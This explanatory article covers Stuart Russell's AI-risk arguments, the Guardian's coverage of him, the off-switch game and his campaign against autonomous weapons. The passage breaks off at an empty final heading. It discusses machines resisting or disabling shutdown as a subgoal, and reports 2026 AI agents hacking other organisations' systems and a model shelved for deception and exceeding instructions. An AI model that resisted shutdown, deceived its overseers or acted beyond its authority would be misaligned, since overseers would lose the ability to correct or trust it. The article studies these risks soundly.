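# Stuart Russell's warnings about AI and their coverage in the Guardian

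## Who Stuart Russell is and what the Guardian has published

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), and since the mid-2010s he has argued publicly that the usual way of building AI could end with people losing control of it. He also campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Guardian, a British daily newspaper, has reported on his campaigning, reviewed one of his books, had him on a podcast and printed an article under his name.

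### Career

Russell, a native of Portsmouth, earned a physics degree at Oxford in 1982 and a doctorate at Stanford in 1986, then joined the Berkeley faculty. He has worked mostly on subjects largely unrelated to catastrophe, including probabilistic reasoning and computer vision. From 2008 to 2011 he also held a post in neurological surgery at the University of California, San Francisco, where he studied the monitoring of patients in intensive care. Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*, a short biography from Cambridge, also credits him with a seismic monitoring system for the nuclear test-ban treaty.

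The textbook is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, a research director at Google. It first appeared in the mid-1990s, and more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries now use it. Russell's *Progress Report* (2020) cites a survey in the journal *Nature* that ranked it the most widely adopted of roughly 80,000 computer science textbooks. This standing explains much of the press interest and makes his warnings partly a criticism of his own teaching. Danny Fortson, who interviewed him for The Times of London when his book *Human Compatible* was new, reported that Russell was preparing an edition of the textbook in which its authors would admit that they "got it all wrong". The fourth edition, published in 2020, has long passages on the risks of the approach that earlier students had learned.

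In 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, awarded $5,555,550 over five years to launch it, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). By 2020 the centre had nine faculty investigators and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers. It aims to turn AI research towards systems that people can still control even when those systems make decisions as well as or better than humans.

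Russell wants to replace what he calls the standard model, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. His everyday example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its objective is to maximise "engagement", and Russell holds that this has pushed users towards extremes and made them less civil. He worries more about superintelligence, which is AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all kinds of thinking. A superintelligent machine with a badly chosen objective could lead to a loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct, redirect or switch off an AI system. In written testimony to the US Senate, included in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell described his research of the past decade as a search for ways to keep power, forever, over "entities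 that will eventually become more powerful than us".

He set out the case for general readers in *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which Viking published on 8 October 2019. In it, he argues that the standard model becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, and proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. Russell hoped to convert his own profession and also wanted to raise public understanding "in a non-sensationalist way", as he put it in his 2020 report. He needed newspapers for the second aim.

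Russell became an Officer of the Order of the British Empire in 2021 and a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2025. He is the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

### The Reith Lectures

Russell reached his largest audience through radio, when he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021. He was the first computer scientist to give the lectures, an annual series that the BBC commissions from a leading figure of the day and broadcasts on Radio 4 and the World Service. The series began in 1948 and is named after Lord Reith, the BBC's first director-general, who believed that broadcasting should enrich the nation's intellectual life. Earlier lecturers include J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1953 and Stephen Hawking in 2016.

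His series had the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence* and consisted of four lectures:

- "The Biggest Event in Human History"
- "AI in warfare"
- "AI in the economy"
- "AI: A Future for Humans"

Russell delivered the 2021 BBC Reith Lectures before audiences in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle, and the journalist Anita Anand chaired them. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) previewed his argument that the current approach to AI is wrong, that people will have less and less control if it continues, and that the remedy is machines that learn about human preferences and defer to them. The BBC broadcast the lectures weekly in December 2021. Russell's *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) puts the audience in the tens of millions but does not explain where the figure comes from.

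Before the last of his four Reith Lectures was broadcast, Russell gave a reason for wanting the platform. In *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, he said that AI was everywhere in the media, yet "the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few". The lectures gave him far more room to explain his views than a newspaper usually can.

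### The Guardian's coverage

This account of the coverage relies on other people's citations, lists and descriptions of the Guardian's articles, not on the articles themselves. Some of the evidence comes from Russell's own centre, which has an interest in showing how widely his ideas have spread. This includes the list of media appearances in Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) and a summary of one article in CHAI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023). Lovelace's *Human compatible book review* (2021) is a source for the podcast from outside the centre. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the latest item, Abdul's *Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts* (2023).

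| Date | Byline | Headline or programme | Kind of piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2016 | Olivia Solon | "The rise of robots" | Article on the new Berkeley centre |
| 13 November 2017 | Ian Sample | "Ban on killer robots urgently needed, say scientists" | News report |
| October 2019 | *Science Weekly* | Episode with Russell | Podcast |
| 24 October 2019 | Ian Sample | "Human Compatible by Stuart Russell review" | Book review |
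| 2 April 2023 | Stuart Russell | "AI has much to offer humanity" | Opinion article |
| 13 May 2023 | Harry Taylor | "Ministers not doing enough to control AI, says UK professor" | Interview, or a news report of one |
| 30 May 2023 | Geneva Abdul | "Risk of extinction by AI should be global priority, say experts" | News report |

Sample's November 2017 report is the first of these to cover Russell as a campaigner. It described the call for a ban on autonomous weapons, which Russell took to a United Nations meeting that year. Sample also reviewed *Human Compatible* two years later, so the Guardian's reviewer already knew Russell's cause.

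The *Science Weekly* podcast led at least one listener to Russell's book. Robin Lovelace, a data scientist who works on transport planning, first encountered Russell's ideas in the episode. He then read the book, his first on the subject, and gave it five out of five. Lovelace also noticed that by February 2021 it had 169 reviews on Amazon's British site and 164 on its American one. The United States has about five times as many people, so the book may have had an unusually strong British readership, but the review counts cannot show what part the Guardian played.

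Russell wrote the April 2023 article himself, unlike the other pieces. According to CHAI, he used it to explain why hundreds of AI researchers had just signed an open letter asking for a pause on the largest AI experiments, and to argue that governments must step in if technology companies refuse to see the risks. Publishing the article is not evidence that the Guardian agreed with him, and none of the documented pieces is an editorial, which would give the newspaper's own view.

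Taylor's piece is harder to classify. Russell lists it as an interview, but on the same day The Times ran an interview by Rhys Blakely, in which Russell compared AI to an alien invasion, and The Independent ran its own story about Britain's failure to protect itself. Taylor may therefore have written up what Russell had told someone else. The government was consulting Russell around the time he made the complaint in the headline. The same report records meetings with him at 10 Downing Street on 20 March 2023 and at the Government Office for Science on 10 May, three days before the article appeared.

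Abdul reported on a one-sentence public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Russell signed the statement, but it is unclear from the listing whether the report mentions him.

The table does not include all of the Guardian's coverage. According to Russell's 2020 report, the paper published three reviews or excerpts of *Human Compatible* and gave it a "best book" award, but only Sample's review can be matched to one of these. The table has no entries between 2019 and 2023, although Guardian articles from the autumn of the Reith Lectures circulate as reposts on other websites. They are left out because they lack an independent description. The search for coverage did not extend past May 2023.

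The Guardian was not especially prominent among the outlets that took an interest in Russell. Of the 37 items in Russell's list for May 2022 to May 2023, two are from the Guardian, two from the Financial Times and two from The Times. The rest are from outlets ranging from CNN to the Beijing News. The list is a selection, so it gives only a rough idea of each outlet's share.

The phrases "say scientists", "says UK professor" and "say experts" in the headlines attribute warnings to people with credentials, which is how news reports ordinarily carry a strong claim without vouching for it. Readers would need the full texts to judge whether the reporters tested the claims, what tone the articles took, how prominently the paper ran them, and how often critics' views appeared alongside Russell's. Anyone accusing the Guardian of being alarmist or credulous, or defending it against that charge, would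 need this evidence.

### How reviewers received *Human Compatible*

In the Guardian, Sample called the book "convincing" and "the most important book on AI this year". "Convincing" is the stronger endorsement, because a book can be the year's most important and still be wrong. Richard Waters was similarly warm in the Financial Times, praising the book's "bracing intellectual rigour".

James McConnachie was less enthusiastic in his review, published on The Times's website on 6 October 2019. He thought the technical parts too difficult and the philosophical parts too easy, and concluded that this was not quite the popular book AI needed, though he found it "fascinating and significant". The publisher's blurb on NetGalley, a site that supplies advance copies to reviewers, quotes only those last three words of his review, next to the Guardian's line about the most important book of the year.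 The blurb credits them to the Sunday Times, which is probably right, since 6 October 2019 was a Sunday and the two papers share a website.

*Nature* published a dissenting review by David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, who was not persuaded that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, raised similar doubts in a *New York Times* essay at the end of that month.

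Specialists were divided over Russell's book. Russell's 2020 report reproduces praise from three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. One of them, Judea Pearl, wrote that the book had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Russell's centre would naturally choose favourable comments on its director's book, but Pearl and the other two had no need of his approval. Guardian readers who saw Sample's word "convincing" in October 2019 were therefore getting one answer to a question on which people in the field disagreed.

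### The Terminator condition

Russell has tried to influence how newspapers word and illustrate his warnings. He told Fortson that he refuses an interview until the journalist agrees not to run it with a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot from the Hollywood films, because the media are "very fond" of attaching one to anything about AI. Fortson found the request "a tad ironic" because Russell was behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down.

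The irony is real, though the two positions are easier to reconcile than Fortson allowed. The Terminator suggests a machine that has become conscious and turned on its makers, but Russell's argument doesn't depend on machines becoming conscious. He told Fortson that nobody understands consciousness and that he would hand back a trillion dollars if someone offered it to him to build a conscious machine. He warns about a machine that carries out its objective too well, and he considers weapons like the drones in his film already possible.

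The condition had limited effect. Fortson ended the interview by admitting that his own newspaper had recently illustrated a review of *Human Compatible* with a Terminator. He described the condition as Russell's general rule, but there is no record of whether Russell asked the Guardian to meet it, or of which pictures the Guardian used.

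## Why machines with fixed goals could escape control

The argument that Russell made in *Human Compatible*, and took to a radio audience in the first and fourth of his Reith Lectures, has four premises:

1. A machine built on the standard model pursues the goal that people give it.
2. People cannot state their goals completely.
3. A capable machine will act to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off.
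4. A wrong goal therefore becomes more dangerous as the machine becomes more capable.

Russell's first lecture covered the history of AI and its risks. According to BBC Radio 4's summary, *The Biggest Event in Human History*, he also asked whether the fears familiar from films are well founded. He saved his remedy for the fourth lecture.

### King Midas and the incomplete goal

AI research has worked on the idea that machines pursue the goals they are given. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces this idea to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take their ends as given. AI researchers applied this view to machines. This standard model works well for Go, where the rules already contain everything that matters.

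Outside board games, people leave things out when they state a goal. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food, his drink and his family. Russell notes that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave a more modern example to Prospect, a British magazine that reported on the first lecture. A machine told to sell more fertility treatment might encourage people to put off having children, so that more of them would need it later. Its builders would not have thought of that strategy, so they could not have ruled it out.

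Midas's wish is a good example of an incomplete goal, but it does not show a loss of control. He would have lost very little if he could have withdrawn the wish when he first found he could not eat. Russell is warning about cases where people notice the mistake but can no longer correct it, and he needs a different example to illustrate them.

### The robot that fetches coffee

A robot told to fetch coffee has no survival instinct, but it cannot fetch anything while it is off, so a plan that keeps it running will score better than one that doesn't. In slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2017), a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, Russell jokes that death isn't bad in itself; it's "just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead".

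The joke is a reply to people such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who has argued that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone builds one in. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on a chapter of the book, Russell answers that self-preservation will arise anyway, as a subgoal of whatever objective engineers give the AI.

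A real coffee robot is no threat, because it cannot foresee that someone might reach for the switch and could do nothing about it if it did. Russell thinks a superintelligent machine would have considered the switch long before anyone reached for it. He compares switching it off to beating the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison assumes that a machine could be as far ahead of people in the open world as AlphaGo is on a board with fixed rules, which a sceptic would dispute. Still, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stay on however capable it is, and a more capable machine is better able to act on that reason. In remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, Russell said the risk lies in the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of running an optimiser that is more intelligent than the people who set its objectives.

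### Could such a machine exist, and would it have common sense?

Melanie Mitchell and David Leslie both doubted in 2019 that superintelligence would arrive. Mitchell questioned whether a machine could surpass the "generality and flexibility of human intelligence" and still keep a computer's speed and precision. Russell usually replies to such doubts by asking what evidence there could be that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He adds that a machine need not be better at everything, since chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans but survive only because humans let them.

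This reply shows at most that superintelligence is possible in principle. AI's progress since 2019 has weakened Mitchell's doubt more, since a single model can now hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks on its own. Some eminent researchers still share the doubt. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and professor emeritus at Berkeley, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that its dominance of public debate is harmful.

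The other disagreement is about common sense. Russell imagines a robot that removes the acid from the oceans in a way that asphyxiates humanity. Leslie "struggles to identify any intelligence" in such a machine, and Mitchell thinks general intelligence cannot exist without common sense, values and social judgment. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing.

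Russell accepts that the machine might know that people will suffocate, but he denies that this would help. If its goal concerns only the oceans, that knowledge does not count against the plan. Likewise, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses that are divisible by 17. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis, the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

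Russell has the stronger logical argument in this exchange, but the thesis only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. Developers train today's language models on vast amounts of human writing and then reward them for sensible answers, and the models pick up a good deal of common sense. But nobody writes down the resulting goals, so a trained system may end up pursuing something its makers never intended, even if they knew exactly what they wanted. This goes beyond the Midas problem because stating the goal more carefully would not solve it.

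### The three principles

Russell proposes to give up the fixed objective altogether. *Human Compatible* offers three principles, which he means as guidance for developers and not as rules to program into a machine:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them, ultimately, from what people do.

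"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far into the future. Russell presented the same principles in his fourth Reith Lecture. BBC Radio 4's *AI*, a summary of that lecture, mentions menus, market research and democracy as existing ways of finding out what people want before giving it to them. *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'* adds that the European Union had asked him whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics could become real ones. He called the laws illogical and unworkable.

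The mathematical version of the proposal is the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing at first what they are. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows how it depends on their actions. The machine starts with a range of guesses about her preferences and revises them as it watches her. Since the person knows the machine is watching, she can also act to teach it.

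Uncertainty about its objective changes a machine's behavior only if the machine may later get more evidence about that objective, such as a person reaching for the off switch. If it can never learn more, it can average its guesses and act as if the result were a fixed goal.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, uses a small assistance game to work out when a machine gains by letting a person switch it off. A robot is considering an action that has some value U to a person. She knows U, but the robot can only assign probabilities to its possible values. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or press the switch.

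Suppose that, as far as the robot knows, U is equally likely to lie anywhere between -40 and +60.

- Acting at once is worth the average of that range, which is 10.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- If the robot waits, the person allows the action whenever U is positive. This happens 60% of the time, and the action is then worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Waiting beats acting by an average of 8, because the person uses the switch in the 40% of cases where the action would do harm, and that harm averages 20 (0.4 × 20 = 8). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Their graphs use bell-shaped probability distributions for the robot's beliefs, but the proof holds for any shape.

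It does depend on the person's judgement. If she pressed the switch at random, she would be no more informative than a bolt of lightning, and the robot would do at least as well to follow its own best guess. Now suppose that she decides wrongly with probability e. She then allows a good action with probability 1 - e and a harmful one with probability e, so waiting is worth

18(1 - e) - 8e = 18 - 26e.

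Acting at once is still worth 10, so waiting is better only if e, the person's error rate, is below 8/26, or about 0.31. The robot should defer to someone who gets one decision in four wrong, but override someone who gets one in three wrong.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. In the table below, the action's average value stays at 10 while the robot becomes more certain of it.

| What the robot believes about U | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Gain from waiting | Error rate at which the gain is gone |
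|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between -40 and +60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0.31 |
| Between -10 and +30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 | 0.10 |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that is certain of U gains nothing from waiting, and any chance of a mistaken veto makes waiting worse than acting. The coffee robot is in this position because its fixed goal amounts to complete certainty that the coffee is worth fetching. A person who can switch it off can therefore only be an obstacle.

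A constant error rate is a crude picture of people, who make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake. The original paper therefore also considers a person who errs mostly when the action hardly matters either way. With bell-shaped beliefs, the gain from waiting is then

σ² × s - |μ| × c.

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of U, and σ² measures how spread out its beliefs are. The average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises is s, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the person's decisions respond strongly to U, and less reason when it has a strong opinion and she often overrules it.

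Sometimes the robot should not wait for human approval. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Engineers also cannot make a machine safe simply by making it as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. In simulations, the value lost to this uncertainty grew more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for applying the method to general-purpose machines.

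### What happens when the machine has learned enough

The table also includes the best-known objection to Russell's scheme, which researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. The machine is supposed to learn what people want, but as it does, its uncertainty should shrink, and so should its reason to defer to them.

Russell's group accepts this consequence up to a point. If a machine knows what a person wants, overriding her mistakes helps her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites later work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, who found that a machine acting on an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. But until the damage is done, people cannot tell whether a machine that is certain is also right. Safety therefore depends on the machine never being more certain than its evidence justifies. Ryan Carey,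 whose work *The Veto Variable* also summarises, showed that a machine that starts with wrong assumptions about people's values or rationality can be impossible to correct even within the framework designed to keep it correctable.

*Human Compatible* proposes a partial safeguard in which the machine must give some probability, however small, to every logically possible human preference, so that it never becomes completely certain. But as the table shows, the machine tolerates less human error as its doubt shrinks, so a very small doubt protects people only if they hardly ever make mistakes.

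A machine could also get round the switch for reasons unrelated to certainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot learns about the person's wishes only from her use of the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes an extension of the game in which even a machine that shares the person's goals can resist shutdown because of private information.

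A more basic difficulty is how to build such a machine. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to serve a person's interests, which is "a difficult open problem". Russell's theorem describes how a machine with the right kind of uncertainty would behave, but engineers do not yet know how to ensure that training a neural network produces one. In 2022 Russell expected the field to return, over the following decade, to systems built from explicit logic and probability, where a designer could write the uncertainty in directly. So far it has not, and the leading systems of 2026 are still large trained networks.

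Uncertainty is still necessary. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the problem as a game in which a person sends the machine messages about her preferences. If her rationality is limited, the machine stays under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, and even that may well not be enough.

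### Learning from people who make mistakes and disagree

A machine that learns what people want from their behaviour has to allow for how often they fail to do what they want. In Russell's example, a machine that assumed a chess player was perfectly rational would conclude from his losing move that he wanted to lose. To avoid such conclusions, it needs a realistic account of how people think, including how they break large projects into layers of smaller tasks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that this is demanding even in theory, because what a machine should infer from one action depends on the person's entire strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

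People also disagree with one another. In a reply published in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell said that conflicting values are "far from impossible to handle", and that machines could settle most moral dilemmas the wrong way without catastrophe, since the survival of the human race is not a dilemma. This is a fair answer if the aim is only to avoid extinction, but a weaker one for a machine whose sole objective is to satisfy human preferences, because it needs a way to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Russell lists this among unsolved problems, along with what to do about the preferences of evil people.

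People's preferences change, and Russell warns that it could be easier for a machine to alter what people want than to provide it. His three principles do not obviously rule this out, since a machine that had changed someone's preferences could then satisfy them very well.

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on tiny problems with around ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, applied them to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible plans the person has in mind. The assistant predicts what the person will do and which blocks belong in the house, then searches ahead for useful moves. In tests with a simulated person, a standard learning method gave no help. The new assistant placed about 27% of the house, and the simulated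 person's own actions fell from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions, and they rated the assistant nearly as helpful as an expert human. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too tall, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

That last behaviour is a small-scale example of deference to correction, and the assistant was not explicitly programmed to do it. But the goal in Minecraft is a fixed arrangement of blocks, and success at building houses is weak evidence about whether a far more capable machine would let people switch it off.

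In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who play the same game repeatedly. They gave the first efficient methods guaranteeing that, over many rounds, the pair's average result approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share, on the standard but unproved assumption that two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are different. The guarantee allows preferences to change, but only on a schedule set before play begins. People's preferences also respond to the technology they use, and the paper proves that when preferences can respond to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn.

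Jordan, who calls superintelligence science fiction, co-wrote the paper with Russell. Evidently a researcher can find assistance games useful without sharing Russell's fears.

### Russell's remarks in 2026 and the agent incidents

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model it had planned to call GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

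"I think it's about time," Russell said of the decision in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian account of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, a goal he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that engineers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

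Russell's remark is close to what he wrote in 2019, although the headline makes it sound like despair, or at least a change of mind. If nobody can specify human preferences completely, a machine should never treat its own version of them as final. The remark also commits him to an answer to the problem of fully updated deference, since a machine that never knows people completely should always have some reason to listen to them.

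The cancelled model came after a summer in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other organisations' systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reached much the same conclusion as Russell. He warned that an AI may adopt harmful subgoals even if no human intends harm, and said of today's systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

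The incidents support part of the argument, because systems already in use took harmful steps that nobody requested, and their makers did not foresee all of those steps. They are much weaker evidence for a loss of control. Breaking into a computer is different from preventing one's own shutdown, and OpenAI could still cancel a model it distrusted. It is also hard to tell whether an agent overstepped because it was single-mindedly pursuing a fixed goal, as in Russell's theory, or because its training had rewarded bad habits.

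The deception that OpenAI found in testing is more troubling for Russell's remedy. In the off-switch game, the person knows what the machine's proposed action is worth. A machine that misleads her makes her more likely to misjudge when to press the switch, which makes the switch a weaker safeguard.

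## The case for banning autonomous weapons

Russell's case for banning autonomous weapons is separate from his warning about loss of control, and it assumes much less about what machines can do. A machine only has to be able to find and attack a person, not be superintelligent or even generally intelligent. Russell made the case in his second Reith Lecture and, at greater length, in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 article for the American magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*.

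### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets on its own. In the article, Russell compares it to a chess program. People write and start the program, but it chooses the moves, often in positions nobody has seen before. Similarly, a person sends the weapon out, and it picks its target from what its camera later records.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside this definition because a person chooses the target. Russell also excludes defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, because the targets they choose are not people. He does not want to ban every military use of AI, and thinks some, such as detecting surprise attacks, could do good.

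### The components already exist

In 2013 the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked Russell to support a ban on autonomous weapons. It feared that robots would mistake children with toy guns for soldiers. Two years later he spoke in Geneva to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. Campaigners, including 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners, were saying these weapons could arrive in 20 to 30 years, but Russell's colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops".

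Russell listed the components of an autonomous weapon that already existed. Small quadcopters could fly through narrow windows in formation, and the software in self-driving cars could track people on video. Programs that played multiplayer video games could make tactical decisions, and piloted drones carried explosives and guns.

An autonomous weapon is in one respect easier to build than a self-driving car, because armies tolerate more mistakes. Russell considers a weapon that works 80% of the time good enough for an army, which can send three to improve its odds. If the three fail independently, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 - 0.2³, or 99.2%. Weapons with the same software will often fail for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower. If failing means killing the wrong person, sending three also increases the risk of such deaths.

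### How the weapons scale

Russell told the diplomats that a lethal quadcopter could be smaller than a tin of shoe polish and kill at close range with three grams of explosive. Swiss government researchers later tested a charge of that size on a model head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. A shipping container could hold a million such weapons, and since none needs a supervisor, a few people could launch them all at once. Russell calls this scenario speculative, but he believes it leads to "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

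One way to test the idea is to count the people each kind of weapon needs. Suppose every piloted drone needs its own pilot, while one person can give the order to any number of autonomous weapons. Suppose also that both kinds need one person on the ground per 100 weapons to charge them and set them out.

| Weapons in the air at once | People needed with pilots | People needed with autonomy |
|---|---|---|
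| 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 + 100 = 10,100 | 1 + 100 = 101 |

With autonomous weapons, the attacker needs nine fewer people in the small attack and 9,999 fewer in the large one. Russell's premise therefore holds, although more weapons still require a larger ground crew, and somebody has to build or buy the weapons.

The number of pilots limits only how many drones an army can fly at once, since the same pilots can fly new drones month after month. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, according to an estimate cited in *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), and its president wanted to produce a million in 2024. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) describes the "mass effect" that cheap drones have created there. States at war can thus use drones in large numbers without autonomy. Autonomy would make more difference to a small group that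 could never train thousands of pilots, or to a government planning a single overwhelming attack.

Russell thinks autonomous weapons are more dangerous because they can select their victims. Some may object to calling them "weapons of mass destruction" for the same reason, since nuclear and chemical weapons kill everyone in the area. An attacker could program a swarm to kill all the males in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or all the members of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. A conflict could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without passing any obvious threshold.

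Russell appealed to governments' self-interest because he did not expect moral arguments to move governments that distrust one another. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would become cheap, spread widely and so reduce American security. Russell believes the same reasoning applies to autonomous weapons. In Geneva, this argument made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British.

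### *Slaughterbots* and Paul Scharre's objections

By 2017 Russell had decided that he could not win the argument with slides, and that pictures of the Terminator led the public to think of autonomous weapons as science fiction. He made the short film *Slaughterbots* with the effects company Space Digital and money from the Future of Life Institute. It opens with the head of a fictional arms company showing a tiny drone to an audience. The drone performs some tricks and then "blasts open the skull of a luckless mannequin", as Crowder (2017) wrote in the introduction to an interview with Russell for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The executive says that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use them to murder members of the US Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end to say that the technologies in the film already exist and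 that someone only needs to combine and shrink them.

The film Slaughterbots went online on 12 November 2017, the day before the Guardian's report on the call for a ban, and was shown at that month's CCW meeting in Geneva. It had more than two million views by late December. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought its sales pitch was real, but the Russian ambassador angrily told him that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Stills from the film began to replace the Terminator in press illustrations, so it may have done more to displace that image than the condition Russell set for interviews.

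Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, thought the film worked well as propaganda and failed "miserably" as an argument. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) gives the opening of his critique. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions that he found in the film:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
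- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre called these questionable at best. The United States was already working on ways to jam, net and shoot down small drones, and he thought chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He added that a treaty would not prevent terrorists from building crude versions.

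Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and they argued that the history of arms control contradicts the claim that a ban would be useless. CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) introduces Scharre's answer, which narrowed the dispute to how governments and other institutions would respond. Both sides agreed on what was technically feasible. Scharre expected armed groups to launch larger and more autonomous drone attacks, but not on a scale that would amount to mass destruction, according to an extract published by DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre.

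The war in Ukraine has given each side of the debate some evidence. Trench Art, a military newsletter, reports that defences are evolving along with drones. It describes a spinning coil of razor wire, apparently a prototype, meant to cut the optical fibres that connect some drones to their pilots. Russian forces use the fibres because nobody can jam them. But a drone that chooses its own target needs neither a fibre nor a radio signal, so defences that cut the link give armies a reason to adopt autonomy. Chicken wire may protect a building but does little for people in the street. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver, who wants governments to start work on defences now, calls this "a hard research problem".

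### Civilians, existing law and verification

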